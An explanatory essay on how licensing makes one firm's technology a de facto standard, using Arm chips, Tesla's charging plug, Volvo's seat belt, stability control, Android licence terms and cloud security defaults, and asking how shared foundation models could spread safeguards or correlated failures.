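# How de facto technical standards spread safety practices and shared failures

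## What a de facto standard is and how licensing creates one

A de facto standard is a technology that most of an industry uses although no law or standards body requires it. Many such standards begin as one firm's product, which other firms license, buy or rent and then build into their own products. In doing so, they also adopt the first firm's safety choices and mistakes.

Car makers have adopted both a protective device and a dangerous one by putting other firms' technology into their own cars. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and, according to Volvo Cars, let every other car maker use the patented design. Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold many car makers an airbag inflator (the device that fills the bag with gas) that could explode when the bag deployed. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), from the US road safety agency, puts the recall at about 67 million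 inflators across nineteen vehicle makers.

### The basic terms

The usual opposite of de facto is de jure, "by law", but economists often use "de jure" more loosely. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) applies it to standards that firms negotiate inside a standards organisation and then adopt voluntarily. Government agencies set the standards that have legal force, which *The ABC's of Standards Activities* (Breitenberg, 2009), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls mandatory standards. A standard can therefore come from a regulator, a committee or the market. Breitenberg's example of a standard from the market is the architecture of the IBM personal computer, an in-house standard that the rest of the industry adopted.

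Strictly, a licence is permission to use something that another party owns. The licensor owns and supplies the technology, and the licensee builds it into its own product, called a downstream product. In a broader sense, licensing also includes supply contracts and cloud subscriptions, because those buyers also depend on technology they did not make and cannot freely change. These contracts may spread safety practices, which are design features, default settings, tests or rules intended to prevent harm.

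A monoculture arises when many organisations rely on the same or nearly the same technology. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a crop that everybody has planted. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) applied it to the algorithms that employers and lenders use to screen applicants. They proved that converging on one algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if no shock comparable to a crop disease occurs and the algorithm is the more accurate choice for each decision-maker alone.

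Failures in different products are correlated when they happen together more often than chance would produce. A common-cause failure is a narrower thing: several failures that one shared fault or event produces. Nuclear engineers have a working definition. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, counts an event as a common-cause failure if it meets four criteria:

- two or more components fail, degrade, or have a deficiency that would make them fail on demand;
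- they do so within a period short enough to put the system's task in doubt;
- a single shared cause and a "coupling mechanism" account for the failures;
- the failures lie within the defined boundary of the component.

Two parts of the definition apply well to licensed technology. It includes latent defects, which are present from the start but appear only later or under particular conditions. It also requires a coupling mechanism, a link through which one cause reaches several components. A licence or supply contract is such a link because it puts the same design into otherwise unrelated products.

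### How one firm's design becomes the standard

Arm, a British processor designer, has created a de facto standard through licensing. According to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), its technology was in more than 99% of the smartphones sold worldwide in the year to March 2026, and its customers have shipped over 350 billion chips based on its designs. No law required these customers to use Arm's designs. Arm develops a processor once and licenses it to many companies, so it can charge each of them a fraction of what the work would cost in-house. It then collects a royalty on every chip. Developers write software for these chips (Arm counts more than 22 million developers), which makes the design more attractive to the next licensee. Arm tells its shareholders that it wants its technology to become a "global standard" among chip makers.

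Farrell and Simcoe describe the general pattern as positive feedback, in which early adoption leads to more adoption until the market tips towards one technology. They are writing about compatibility, the ability of products to work together, but a shared component can become standard without it. Car makers can all end up using the same inflator because buying it costs each of them less than developing one, even though their cars never have to connect to each other.

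How much a standard specifies affects what the companies using it end up sharing. Breitenberg distinguishes a performance standard, which for a water pipe might set the pressure the pipe has to withstand, from a design standard, which might set the gauge of copper. Under a performance standard, each manufacturer finds its own way to make the pipe, so a manufacturer's mistake mostly affects its own pipes. A design standard allows less variety. If all builders buy the finished pipe from one factory, there is almost no variety left, so a flaw in the casting ends up in every house and an improvement ends up in every new one.

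### Five forms of licensing

Licensing arrangements differ in how much they share and in who keeps control. The table below lists five forms and their usual terms, although contracts vary. The last form, the AI model, comes in two versions. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud firm, and customers use it over a network. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

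| Form | Who holds the working copy | Who can change it | Who can see inside it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent licence | Each licensee, which makes its own version | Each licensee | Anyone can read the patent; the licensee knows its own version | The licensor can end the licence; products already sold keep working |
| Licensed design, such as a processor | Each licensee, and then the owner of each device | The licensor; the licensee too, if it has paid for that right | The licensor, and the licensee as far as the contract allows | The licensor can end the licence and try to stop sales; chips already sold keep working |
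| Supplied component | The owner of each finished product | The supplier | The supplier; the buyer can test the part or take it apart | The supplier can stop deliveries; parts already fitted stay in use |
| Hosted service | The licensor | The licensor; the licensee can adjust some settings | The licensor | The licensor, for every customer at once |
| AI model as a service | The developer or a cloud firm | The developer; the licensee can add instructions and sometimes further training | The developer; others see mainly the outputs | The developer or cloud firm, for every customer at once |
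| AI model as downloadable weights | Everyone who has downloaded it | Everyone who has downloaded it | Anyone can examine the weights; the training data may stay private | Each operator, for its own copy only |

How failures and repairs spread depends on whether products share one working copy or each contain their own. One operator controls a hosted service, so a single bad change can reach every product that depends on it at nearly the same time, and so can a single correction. A physical part is built into millions of separate objects. These may all have the same flaw yet fail months or years apart, depending on the conditions each is used in, and someone has to find each part to replace it.

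A licensee that can alter the technology can repair a fault without waiting for the licensor, but it can also remove a safeguard that it finds inconvenient. Arm sells different degrees of the right to make changes. Some customers license a finished processor design. Others license only the instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, and design the circuits themselves, as Apple has done for its phones and tablets since 2012. CRN's *Arm's IPO Filing*, an article on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that customers who design their own circuits pay Arm less. A mistake in the instruction set could affect both kinds of customer, but a mistake in Arm's circuits would not affect a chip whose circuits Apple designed. In March 2026 Arm added a third option by offering finished chips of its own.

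Anyone who can examine the inner workings of a technology has a chance of finding a latent defect before it does harm. A buyer that can only test a part can miss a defect that appears only after ten years of heat or in response to an unusual request. The licensor knows more but has commercial reasons to keep that knowledge private. An outside inspector usually starts with less access than either the buyer or the licensor.

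A licensor's power to switch off a technology is most useful when something has gone wrong and harm is continuing, but it is also a hazard, because withdrawing the technology may stop every product that depends on it. How quickly this can happen varies widely. Arm once gave the US chip maker Qualcomm 60 days' notice that it would cancel the licence under which Qualcomm designs its own processors. If the two did not settle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm to cancel Qualcomm's architecture license as feud intensifies*, Arm would demand that Qualcomm stop selling numerous products. Their wider dispute went to court, and Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Says US Court Rejects Arm’s Final Claim in Lawsuit* (2025) relays Qualcomm's statement that a Delaware court found no breach of its licence agreements. Arm still listed lawsuits with Qualcomm as pending in its 2026 report. So the owner of a licensed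 design has to argue its case before it can withdraw the technology, and even then the chips already in use keep working. The operator of a hosted service can cut off access directly, but no one can centrally switch off model weights that have been downloaded.

### Licensed standards and regulated ones

A licensed standard can bind an industry as firmly as a regulation, but it arises without any public procedure. In the United States, an agency that wants to impose a safety rule generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can later review. Standards organisations cannot compel anyone, but most American ones follow similar practices. The accepted principles Breitenberg lists include advance public notice, a chance for all interested parties to comment before approval, and a right of appeal for anyone harmed by the result. Many of these organisations also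 ask members to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, as Farrell and Simcoe explain.

A licensor whose technology has become standard through the market alone owes the public none of this by virtue of its position. It decides what goes into the next version. Unless some other law applies, it need not publish the design, its test results or its reasons, and outsiders have no right to appeal its decisions. Licensees have whatever rights to notice, information or compensation they negotiated in their contracts. Large licensees may be able to negotiate substantial rights. Arm's five biggest customers, for example, bring in about 57% of its revenue, so it presumably listens to their complaints. A small licensee has much less bargaining power, and the person who buys the downstream product is usually not a party to the contract.

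A licensee is still free to leave. A car maker that dislikes a supplier can switch to another when the contract ends, whereas a company can escape a regulation only by leaving the market it governs. Switching may be very expensive, however. All of Qualcomm's processors for phones and personal computers rely on Arm's instruction set, according to Tom's Hardware, so leaving Arm would mean redesigning them. The licensor can be responsible for part of this cost. Farrell and Simcoe point out that a platform owner with many existing users will favour designs that preserve or raise the cost of switching.

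Setting a standard without a formal procedure can be faster than reaching consensus. In a 1990 survey that Farrell and Simcoe cite, people who worked on standards named delay as a major problem. A dominant firm can avoid deadlock by making the decision itself. A licensor that discovers a hazard can change its design without waiting for a committee to vote, though it may choose not to. Farrell and Simcoe call a party that imposes a standard a "dictator", and they caution that dictators are not always benevolent or good at spotting the best technology.

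Voluntary standards can also become compulsory. A private engineering society first issued the American boiler code in 1914, and by 2009, Breitenberg reports, 49 states had adopted all or part of it. Buyers can have a similar effect without legislation. In health care, where fear of lawsuits is widespread, informed buyers often insist on products that meet the voluntary standards, so manufacturers must comply to compete. Breitenberg calls such standards "quasi-mandatory", a term that also fits many licensed technologies.

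### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other companies adapt for many products. To build a product on one, a company connects its software to a hosted model or runs downloaded weights. It then shapes the model's behaviour with written instructions, its own documents, or fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

The economics resemble Arm's. Training such a model costs so much that the developer must spread the expense over many uses, which is why *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls sharing "endemic" to this way of building AI. Both versions of the AI model in the table were already in wide use then. Users had downloaded BERT, an open-weight language model from Google, 24 million times in a single month, and hundreds of applications ran on GPT-3, a hosted model from OpenAI. Even large companies with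 their own AI teams now license from competitors. In January 2026, Google and Apple, which compete in phones, announced that Apple would base its next generation of foundation models on Google's Gemini (Google 2026). This arrangement falls somewhere between the two AI rows of the table, because the model comes from a rival but Apple's AI features still run on Apple's devices and private cloud system.

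When most of an industry depends on one licensor, in AI or elsewhere, three questions arise. The first is whether the licensor's built-in safeguards reach downstream products intact, or whether licensees weaken them, switch them off or never receive them. The second is how strongly a shared component correlates failures, and whether better shared technology makes up for it. *Picking on the Same Person* belongs to a line of research on what *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems with a common component will tend to fail the same people, but the strength of this effect and any offsetting benefit have to be measured. The third is how dependence on one licensor affects auditing, the inspection of a product by someone other than its maker. One thorough audit of a shared component could serve a whole industry, provided that the licensor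 gives inspectors access and they examine the component that licensees actually use.

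## Why companies adopt a rival's technology, and why they sometimes refuse

All three questions arise only if companies will build on another firm's technology, sometimes a direct competitor's. The simplest reason to do so is to save money. Suppose a technology costs $1 billion to develop and very little to copy. If ten firms each develop their own version, they spend $10 billion in total. If one firm develops it and charges the other nine $200 million each, it takes in $1.8 billion, and each licensee saves $800 million.

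High fixed costs explain why an industry might have few suppliers, but economists use network effects to explain why buyers would care which supplier other buyers choose.

### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of this value. A telephone is more useful when more households have one. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits everyone who owns that computer. Service also matters. Foreign car makers initially sold fewer cars in new markets because buyers knew that few garages could repair them.

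In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network with an expected size of y. The model uses expected size because buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. The same costs and tastes can therefore produce either one dominant firm or several competing ones.

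Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with rivals' products, even when compatibility would benefit society. Firms with small networks tend to favour it.

### How chance can decide the winner

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) studies how such a market develops one buyer at a time. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. Nobody can predict beforehand which side will win, and the winning side need not be the better one.

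Arthur's best-known model appeared in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Firms arrive in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia entry by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a version with small numbers. When nobody has adopted either technology, a firm gets a payoff of 10 from the one it prefers and 8 from the other. Each technology's payoff then rises by 1 for every ten firms that adopt it.

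At first every firm follows its own taste, so the lead moves back and forth like a running count of coin tosses. Suppose 50 firms have chosen A and 29 have chosen B. A firm that prefers B would get 10 + 2.9 = 12.9 from B but 8 + 5 = 13 from A, so it chooses A. That widens A's lead and strengthens the next firm's reason to choose A, so B never gains another adopter. Any lead of more than 20 has this effect, which economists call lock-in. One technology is certain to reach such a lead eventually, and each is equally likely to do so at the start. If A gets ten adopters ahead early, its chance of winning rises to about three in four.

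Lock-in is also hard to reverse. Suppose A has 90 adopters and B has 29 when a regulator discovers that B is safer and offers a subsidy worth 2 to any firm that chooses B. A firm that prefers B would get 14.9 from B, including the subsidy, but 17 from A, so it still chooses A.

In this version neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which one of them is. All firms now have the same tastes, and B starts badly but improves faster:

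| Firms that have already adopted the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first firm would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so it chooses A. Every later firm also does best by choosing A when its turn comes, because A keeps improving while B, which has no adopters, stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, the next firm gets 19 from A, but it would have gotten 31 from B if the same 90 firms had chosen B.

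Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that B's owner could prevent this outcome by selling B below cost at first and raising the price later. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology, but licensed technologies have owners, so the objection is serious here. However, this strategy requires someone to know early that B will turn out better, and Puffert replies that people rarely have such foresight about new technology.

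The historical evidence that inferior technologies can become standards is mixed. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite studies that put the advantage of its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, at 6% or less. Nuclear power may be a better example. Cowan (2009), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors came to dominate the market largely because they were adopted early and developed heavily, although they are considered inferior to other designs.

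This process does not reliably select the safest design, because safety affects a firm's choice only if the firm can observe it and stands to gain from it. A defect that nobody has discovered yet cannot affect the choice. Wide adoption can make a design safer later, as engineers learn from experience and produce more reliable versions, which Arthur notes happened with supersonic aircraft. But this benefits whichever design won, so nobody finds out how safe the abandoned one might have become.

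### Tesla's charging plug

Tesla has offered other car makers two of its technologies, with very different results. On 11 November 2022 it published the design of its charging plug, named it the North American Charging System (NACS) and invited everyone to use it. In *Opening the North American Charging System* (2022), Tesla pointed out that cars with its plug outnumbered those with the rival plug, CCS, by two to one, and that its network had 60% more charging posts than all CCS networks combined.

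Ford agreed to adopt Tesla's charging plug on 25 May 2023. General Motors, Rivian, Volvo and Mercedes-Benz followed by early July, when a market-research firm was already calling the plug the de facto standard for North America. According to ABI Research's *CCS Is Dead in North America as Tesla’s NACS Plug Takes Over* (2023), the companies that would be using it, including Tesla, accounted for over 80% of US battery-electric car sales in 2022. By February 2024 most of the other major car makers selling in North America had also committed to it.

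Carmakers adopted Tesla's charging standard largely because of a network effect. When the Volkswagen Group joined them in December 2023, the head of its American business said in a statement published by Porsche, one of the group's brands, that customers could gain access to more than 15,000 additional charging points. He compared this with the Electrify America network, which had nearly 4,000.

A formal standard came only after the car makers had chosen. The engineering society SAE International (2023) announced J3400, its first technical report on the plug, on 19 December 2023. It upgraded the report to a recommended practice in September 2024 and issued a full technical standard for the plug's dimensions in 2025. The Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2023), a US government body, explained that the industry needed an independently run standard once several car makers had announced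 their plans. Car makers that had adopted a competitor's design thus gained a say in how it would change.

Tesla had reasons to share its plug, even though it had the largest network and Katz and Shapiro's model suggests such a company would resist compatibility. The US government was offering $7.5 billion to build chargers, and only chargers that served several brands of car could qualify. Drivers of other brands are also paying customers. *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Tesla's prices for drivers without a membership rose by 15% in a year. Sharing the plug has not ended Tesla's lead in building chargers. According to *America Now Has More Than 80,000 Public Fast Charging Ports* (Kothari, 2026), Tesla added 1,287 of the 4,106 fast-charging ports that opened in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other company.

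### Tesla's driving software and its competitors

Tesla's other offer was Full Self-Driving, software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, mentioned preliminary licensing talks in early 2021 and said in April 2024 that there was a good chance of a deal that year. In November 2025 he wrote that other car makers "don't want it". Electrek's *Elon Musk admits other automakers don’t want to license Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’* quotes his complaint that companies occasionally got in touch about a tiny programme five years away, with "unworkable requirements for Tesla".

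Musk did not list those requirements. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had given a different reason for turning the software down, saying he considered the system from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, to be better. Electrek suspects that liability was the obstacle, with car makers wanting Tesla to cover the cost of crashes and Tesla refusing. This is plausible, since Mercedes-Benz accepted legal liability for its own Drive Pilot system while it is engaged, but no car maker told Electrek so. Electrek also says that established car makers generally set requirements and test against them before release, whereas Tesla releases unfinished software and relies on customers' driving to help validate it.

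A car maker can adopt a competitor's charging plug much more easily than a competitor's driving software. It can measure every part of the plug and manufacture its own, and its customers immediately get thousands more places to charge. Driving software gives buyers no comparable network. It is also far harder to inspect, and an error in it can kill someone.

Car makers are nevertheless willing to license driving software from companies that do not sell cars. Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Jeep and Maserati, partnered in May 2026 with Wayve, a British company whose software learns to drive from recordings of real journeys. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that the companies fitted the same system to a small Fiat 500e and a Maserati SUV in under four weeks each. Stellantis plans to sell the system in North America from 2028, with the driver still supervising.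 Because the software can be fitted so quickly, it is easy to spread across many models, and very different cars could then make the same driving errors.

Mercedes-Benz and Wayve signed a production agreement in September 2026 and aim for assisted city driving within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz, Wayve agree production deal for AI driving system* (Vimal, 2026). A month later, Mercedes-Benz expanded its work on automated driving with the chip maker Nvidia, according to *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia* (Vimal, 2026). Working with two suppliers gives Mercedes-Benz an alternative if one falls behind or raises its price. These agreements concern future cars, so they show what car makers are prepared to buy but not yet how well the software performs for customers.

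### AI models

Competing is especially expensive for developers of foundation models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That sum covers running models for customers as well as training them, so it is not the price of a single model. But few companies could finance anything similar, and most that want a leading model have to license one.

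Apple could afford to spend heavily on its own models but chose Google's Gemini. The two companies said in a joint statement that Apple had evaluated the options and found Google's technology to be the most capable foundation. Apple runs the AI features on its own systems, which gives it more control than a customer of an ordinary hosted service has.

Other companies avoid depending on a hosted service by downloading a model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they worked well and were cheap and easy to customise. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs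 consider this use a security risk, and their report argues for keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warn that removing the models later would take years. The examples show that well-known companies use these models, but they don't establish the models' market share.

No single AI model has become the standard the way Arm's designs have in smartphones. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Three weeks earlier, a different Google model had held first place. Companies also compete on price. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in the company's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Amazon's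 Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*).

The best models come from a small group of companies, but customers can choose among them, and one product can use several. A company that uses Gemini gains little directly when another company does the same, whereas a driver benefits when other drivers adopt the same plug, because more chargers will fit it. Arthur found that technologies can share a market when the benefits of further adoption level off. AI models may share the market in this way, unless the tools and habits that companies build around one model make it too expensive to switch.

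## How safety practices spread through shared technology in cars, phones and cloud services

A company that builds on another firm's technology can pick up that firm's safety practices in three ways. The practice may be part of the design, like a seat belt. The licence may require it, as Google's contracts with phone makers do. Or the supplier may switch it on by default, as cloud companies do with some security settings. It is harder to tell how much safety came from sharing the technology and how much laws, customers or bad publicity would have brought about anyway.

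### Volvo's three-point belt

Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats for Saab before Volvo hired him in 1958. Volvo already sold a diagonal chest belt, but its accident investigators found that people wearing it could still fall out if a door opened. Bohlin ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips, and joined them low beside the hip, where the wearer could fasten them with one hand. Bohlin (1977), *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, explains that the belt should press on the pelvis and chest, the strongest parts of the body, and stay off the soft abdomen. The German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* dates the Swedish patent application to August 1958. The belt became standard in the front seats of Volvos in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963.

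Accounts differ on when Volvo let its competitors use the design. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to about 1963. Berg's *Sixty years of Volvo’s seatbelt patent* (2022) reports that the US patent was open to everyone from the day it was granted, 10 July 1962. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* mentions the gift right after describing the 1959 launch but gives no date. On any of these accounts, American car makers could copy the belt free by about 1963, but almost none did. In the 1967 model year, only 0.65% of new cars in the United States had three-point belts in front, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a report for the road safety agency NHTSA.

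Volvo also supplied evidence for the belt in *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967), which compared belted and unbelted people among 37,511 front-seat occupants. Unbelted occupants died in crashes at all speeds, but nobody wearing the belt died in a crash below 60 mph. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the crash speed and the type of injury. Almost all the cars had belts, but people used only 26% of them.

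Comparisons like this tend to overstate the benefit of seat belts. Kahane points out that people who buckle up also drive more carefully, and that some uninjured people say they were wearing a belt when they were not. Bohlin's later data, which skewed towards more severe accidents, showed 24% fewer injuries overall among belted occupants and 68% fewer serious injuries.

Bohlin believed that the 1967 study was decisive in persuading the US government to keep shoulder belts in the rule that took effect in January 1968. The rule required a shoulder belt only where a lap belt alone could not stop a test dummy from reaching the frame above the windscreen, and it did not require the two belts to form a single unit, so it was weaker than popular histories suggest. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard in 1968, but American manufacturers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts. Only about 15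 to 25% of the people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. The three-point belt's share of new cars then stalled at about a quarter until a new rule required the combined belt from September 1973, and the share reached 100% in the 1974 model year.

In the early 1980s, nearly all new American cars had three-point seat belts, but only 11% of drivers used them. Use rose from 14% in 1984 to 42% in 1987, as laws requiring it took effect in 29 states. In Germany, use rose from around 60% to over 90% after the government introduced fines in 1984. Design changes also increased use in Volvo's Swedish accident data, by 25% for belts that retracted by themselves and by 64% for a "fasten seat belt" reminder.

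### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control helps a driver whose car is starting to skid. Sensors measure how fast the car is turning, and a computer compares this with where the driver is steering. If the car begins to spin in a left-hand bend, the system automatically and briefly brakes the right front wheel to straighten the car.

Bosch, a German parts supplier, developed stability control from its antilock brakes. According to Bosch's *Staying on track*, it set up a joint project with Daimler-Benz in 1992, and the technology went on sale in the Mercedes S-Class in 1995, mostly as an optional extra. Two years later a much cheaper Mercedes, the A-Class, rolled over in a Swedish magazine's test that simulated swerving around an elk. Mercedes recalled 130,000 cars to fit them with stability control, according to the European Patent Office's *Anton van Zanten*, and made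 it standard on the model. Other car makers soon followed. Bosch reportedly sold 52 million systems between 1995 and 2010, before the European Union required them in all new cars.

Bosch was the pioneer but not the only large supplier. The Auto Channel (2005) reported that Continental expected to deliver more than 2.2 million units to North American car makers in 2006, and Just Auto quotes a TRW engineer as saying the company supplied more than a dozen manufacturers. A car maker could therefore adopt the practice without depending on Bosch.

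Stability control had a large effect on deaths. Kahane compared the last three model years without it to the first three with it, using crashes the system could not have influenced as a baseline. Fatal rollovers fell by 60% in cars and by 74% in SUVs, vans and pickups. Other fatal single-vehicle crashes, mostly vehicles leaving the road and hitting something, fell by 31% in cars and 45% in the larger vehicles. Kahane found no clear effect on collisions with pedestrians, which seldom begin with a skid.

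Car makers adopted stability control much more readily than Volvo's free seat belt design. One likely reason is that Bosch earned money on every stability control unit, so it had good reason to promote the technology, while Volvo gained nothing when a competitor fitted its belt. Stability control also reused parts of the antilock brakes that many cars already had, and the elk test gave car makers a very public reason to buy it.

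### How much the rules added

The United States has required many safety technologies, so readers can compare how common each one was before and after its rule. The figures below are Kahane's estimates for new passenger cars. The door lock figures are rough because NHTSA does not know exactly when each model got stronger locks.

| Technology | Early share of new cars | Before the federal rule took full effect | After |
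|---|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | 20% in 1960 | 99% in 1967 | Lap or three-point belts in all cars from 1968 |
| Stronger door locks | 14% in 1962 | 86% in 1967 | 100% in 1968 |
| Three-point front belts | 0.3% in 1965 | 26% in 1973 | 100% in 1974 |
| Stability control | 0.3% in 1998 | 20% in 2007, when NHTSA issued the rule; 89% in 2011 | 100% in 2012 |
| Belts that tighten in a crash and then yield slightly | 0.3% in 1995 | No rule | 100% in 2007 |

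A federal rule was decisive for the three-point belt but not for every other safety feature. Car makers strengthened their door locks under a voluntary engineering standard, and the share of investigated crashes in which a door came open fell from 43% in cars built before 1956 to 12% in those built in 1967 and 1968. Belts that tighten and then yield in a crash spread to every new car without any requirement. Lap belts did not spread purely by choice, since about half the states had laws on belts or their anchor points by 1964, well before the federal government acted.

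Stability control spread through both voluntary adoption and regulation. NHTSA found that 29% of light vehicles from the 2006 model year had it and that manufacturers planned to reach 71% by 2011 without a rule. It expected stability control to prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year once every vehicle on the road had it, and it attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule. By that estimate, voluntary adoption accounts for nearly three quarters of the benefit. This assumes that manufacturers would have followed their plans without a rule, but they may have made those plans expecting one. The rule mattered most to people buying cheap cars. By 2007, more than half of new SUVs, vans and pickups had stability control, but less than a quarter of cars did. Bosch estimated that 82% of new cars worldwide had it in 2020, although no worldwide rule required it.

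Kahane also estimated how many lives each technology saved. He started with the deaths in modern cars and estimated how many more people would have died without each safety feature. Suppose 381 belted drivers die in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. Without the air bags, 510 would have died. Without belts as well, 879 would have died, and if the cars also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died. The three features together saved 619 people.

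This method gives a total of 613,501 lives saved across all vehicles from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts of all types account for 329,715 of these and stability control for 6,169. The figure for stability control is small mainly because the technology was new. Only a fifth of the cars on the road had it in 2012, yet it saved 1,362 people that year. Kahane concludes that safety technology had little effect before the first federal standards of 1968. But few people wore belts then, and vehicles with new equipment take many years to replace older ones, so the timing alone does not prove that the standards caused the later increase in lives saved.

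These totals also don't measure what Volvo achieved by giving up its patent rights, because they include lap belts, which Volvo did not invent, and depend heavily on laws that made people buckle up. The free licence removed one obstacle. When the US government finally required a combined belt, manufacturers had a proven design they could use without paying Volvo.

### Conditions in the Android licence

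Google has more control over phone makers than Volvo had over other car companies. Anyone may use the basic Android software without Google's permission, but a manufacturer that wants the Play Store and Google's other apps needs a licence, which Google grants only for devices that pass its compatibility tests. The tests mainly check that apps run properly, but the underlying requirements also cover security, such as preventing one app from accessing another's data.

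Google has had to adjust its Android requirements to what phone makers can manage. In 2014 it announced that new phones running Android 5 would encrypt their storage by default, then relaxed the rule because encryption slowed some phones down. A year later, with Android 6, it made encryption compulsory for new phones with fast enough processors.

For years the licence did much less to make manufacturers repair security flaws after a phone had gone on sale. In October 2018 the technology site The Verge reported that a new contract required these repairs for models launched after January 2018 with more than 100,000 users. Manufacturers had to support these phones for at least two years and provide at least four security updates in the first year. At the end of each month, the phones also had to be free of any flaw that Google had identified more than 90 days earlier. If a manufacturer fell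 behind, Google could refuse to approve its future phones, which is a serious threat because Android phones without the Play Store are hard to sell outside China.

Google reported in its security review for 2018 that 84% more devices received a security update in the last quarter of that year than in the same quarter of 2017. The contract probably contributed, but so did a 2017 redesign of Android that made updates cheaper to produce. The figure also counts any update, however late. A licensor also has to check compliance. In April 2018 the German firm SRLabs reported that, of about 1,200 phones whose software it had tested, some lacked patches that their settings screens listed as installed.

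Conditions like these can also protect the licensor's market position. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because its contracts barred manufacturers that wanted Google's apps from selling any phone with an unapproved version of Android. Google argued that it needed such terms to keep Android from splitting into incompatible versions. A licensor can use the same power to require security updates and to keep out competitors, and AI developers' use policies could raise the same problem.

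### Default settings in cloud services

A cloud company can change its customers' behaviour through default settings, without a test or a contract clause, because most customers keep the defaults. One example is multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to break in. Microsoft had offered this to business customers for years, but its engineers told a security conference in 2020 that only 11% of business accounts used it.

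In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on security defaults, a package that includes multi-factor login, for new customers. Alex Weinert, then in charge of its identity security, reported the results in *Raising the Baseline Security for All Organizations in the World* (2022). More than 30 million organisations had the package, most left it on, and they suffered 80% fewer break-ins than Microsoft's customers as a whole. Microsoft then began extending it to earlier customers who had never chosen their own settings, and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts.

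The 80% figure does not isolate the effect of the default. Organisations with the package were newer and probably smaller than average, so attackers may have been less interested in them. The evidence for multi-factor login itself is better. Meyer and colleagues, in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), studied Microsoft accounts that had shown suspicious activity and estimated that multi-factor login cut the risk of a break-in by about 99%, even where the password had already leaked. If that is roughly right, most of the remaining risk comes from accounts without multi-factor login, which a default can reach.

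Amazon had less success with a safer default. Many companies had exposed private files by accidentally making their online storage public. Amazon introduced a setting to block public access in 2018 and turned it on for all new storage "buckets" in April 2023. The monitoring company Datadog found in its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) that 79% of its customers' buckets had this protection, up from 73% a year before. But the share that anyone could open hardly changed, going from 1.5% to 1.48%. The default may well have prevented new mistakes, but it did not change the settings of existing buckets, and some companies make files public on purpose, for instance to run a website.

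### Custom as a legal benchmark

American courts accept an industry's custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If a manufacturer leaves out a protection that all its competitors provide, an injured customer can cite the omission as evidence of negligence, even if no regulation requires the protection. A licensor whose design or default setting becomes common practice can therefore influence the legal standard for companies that have no contract with it.

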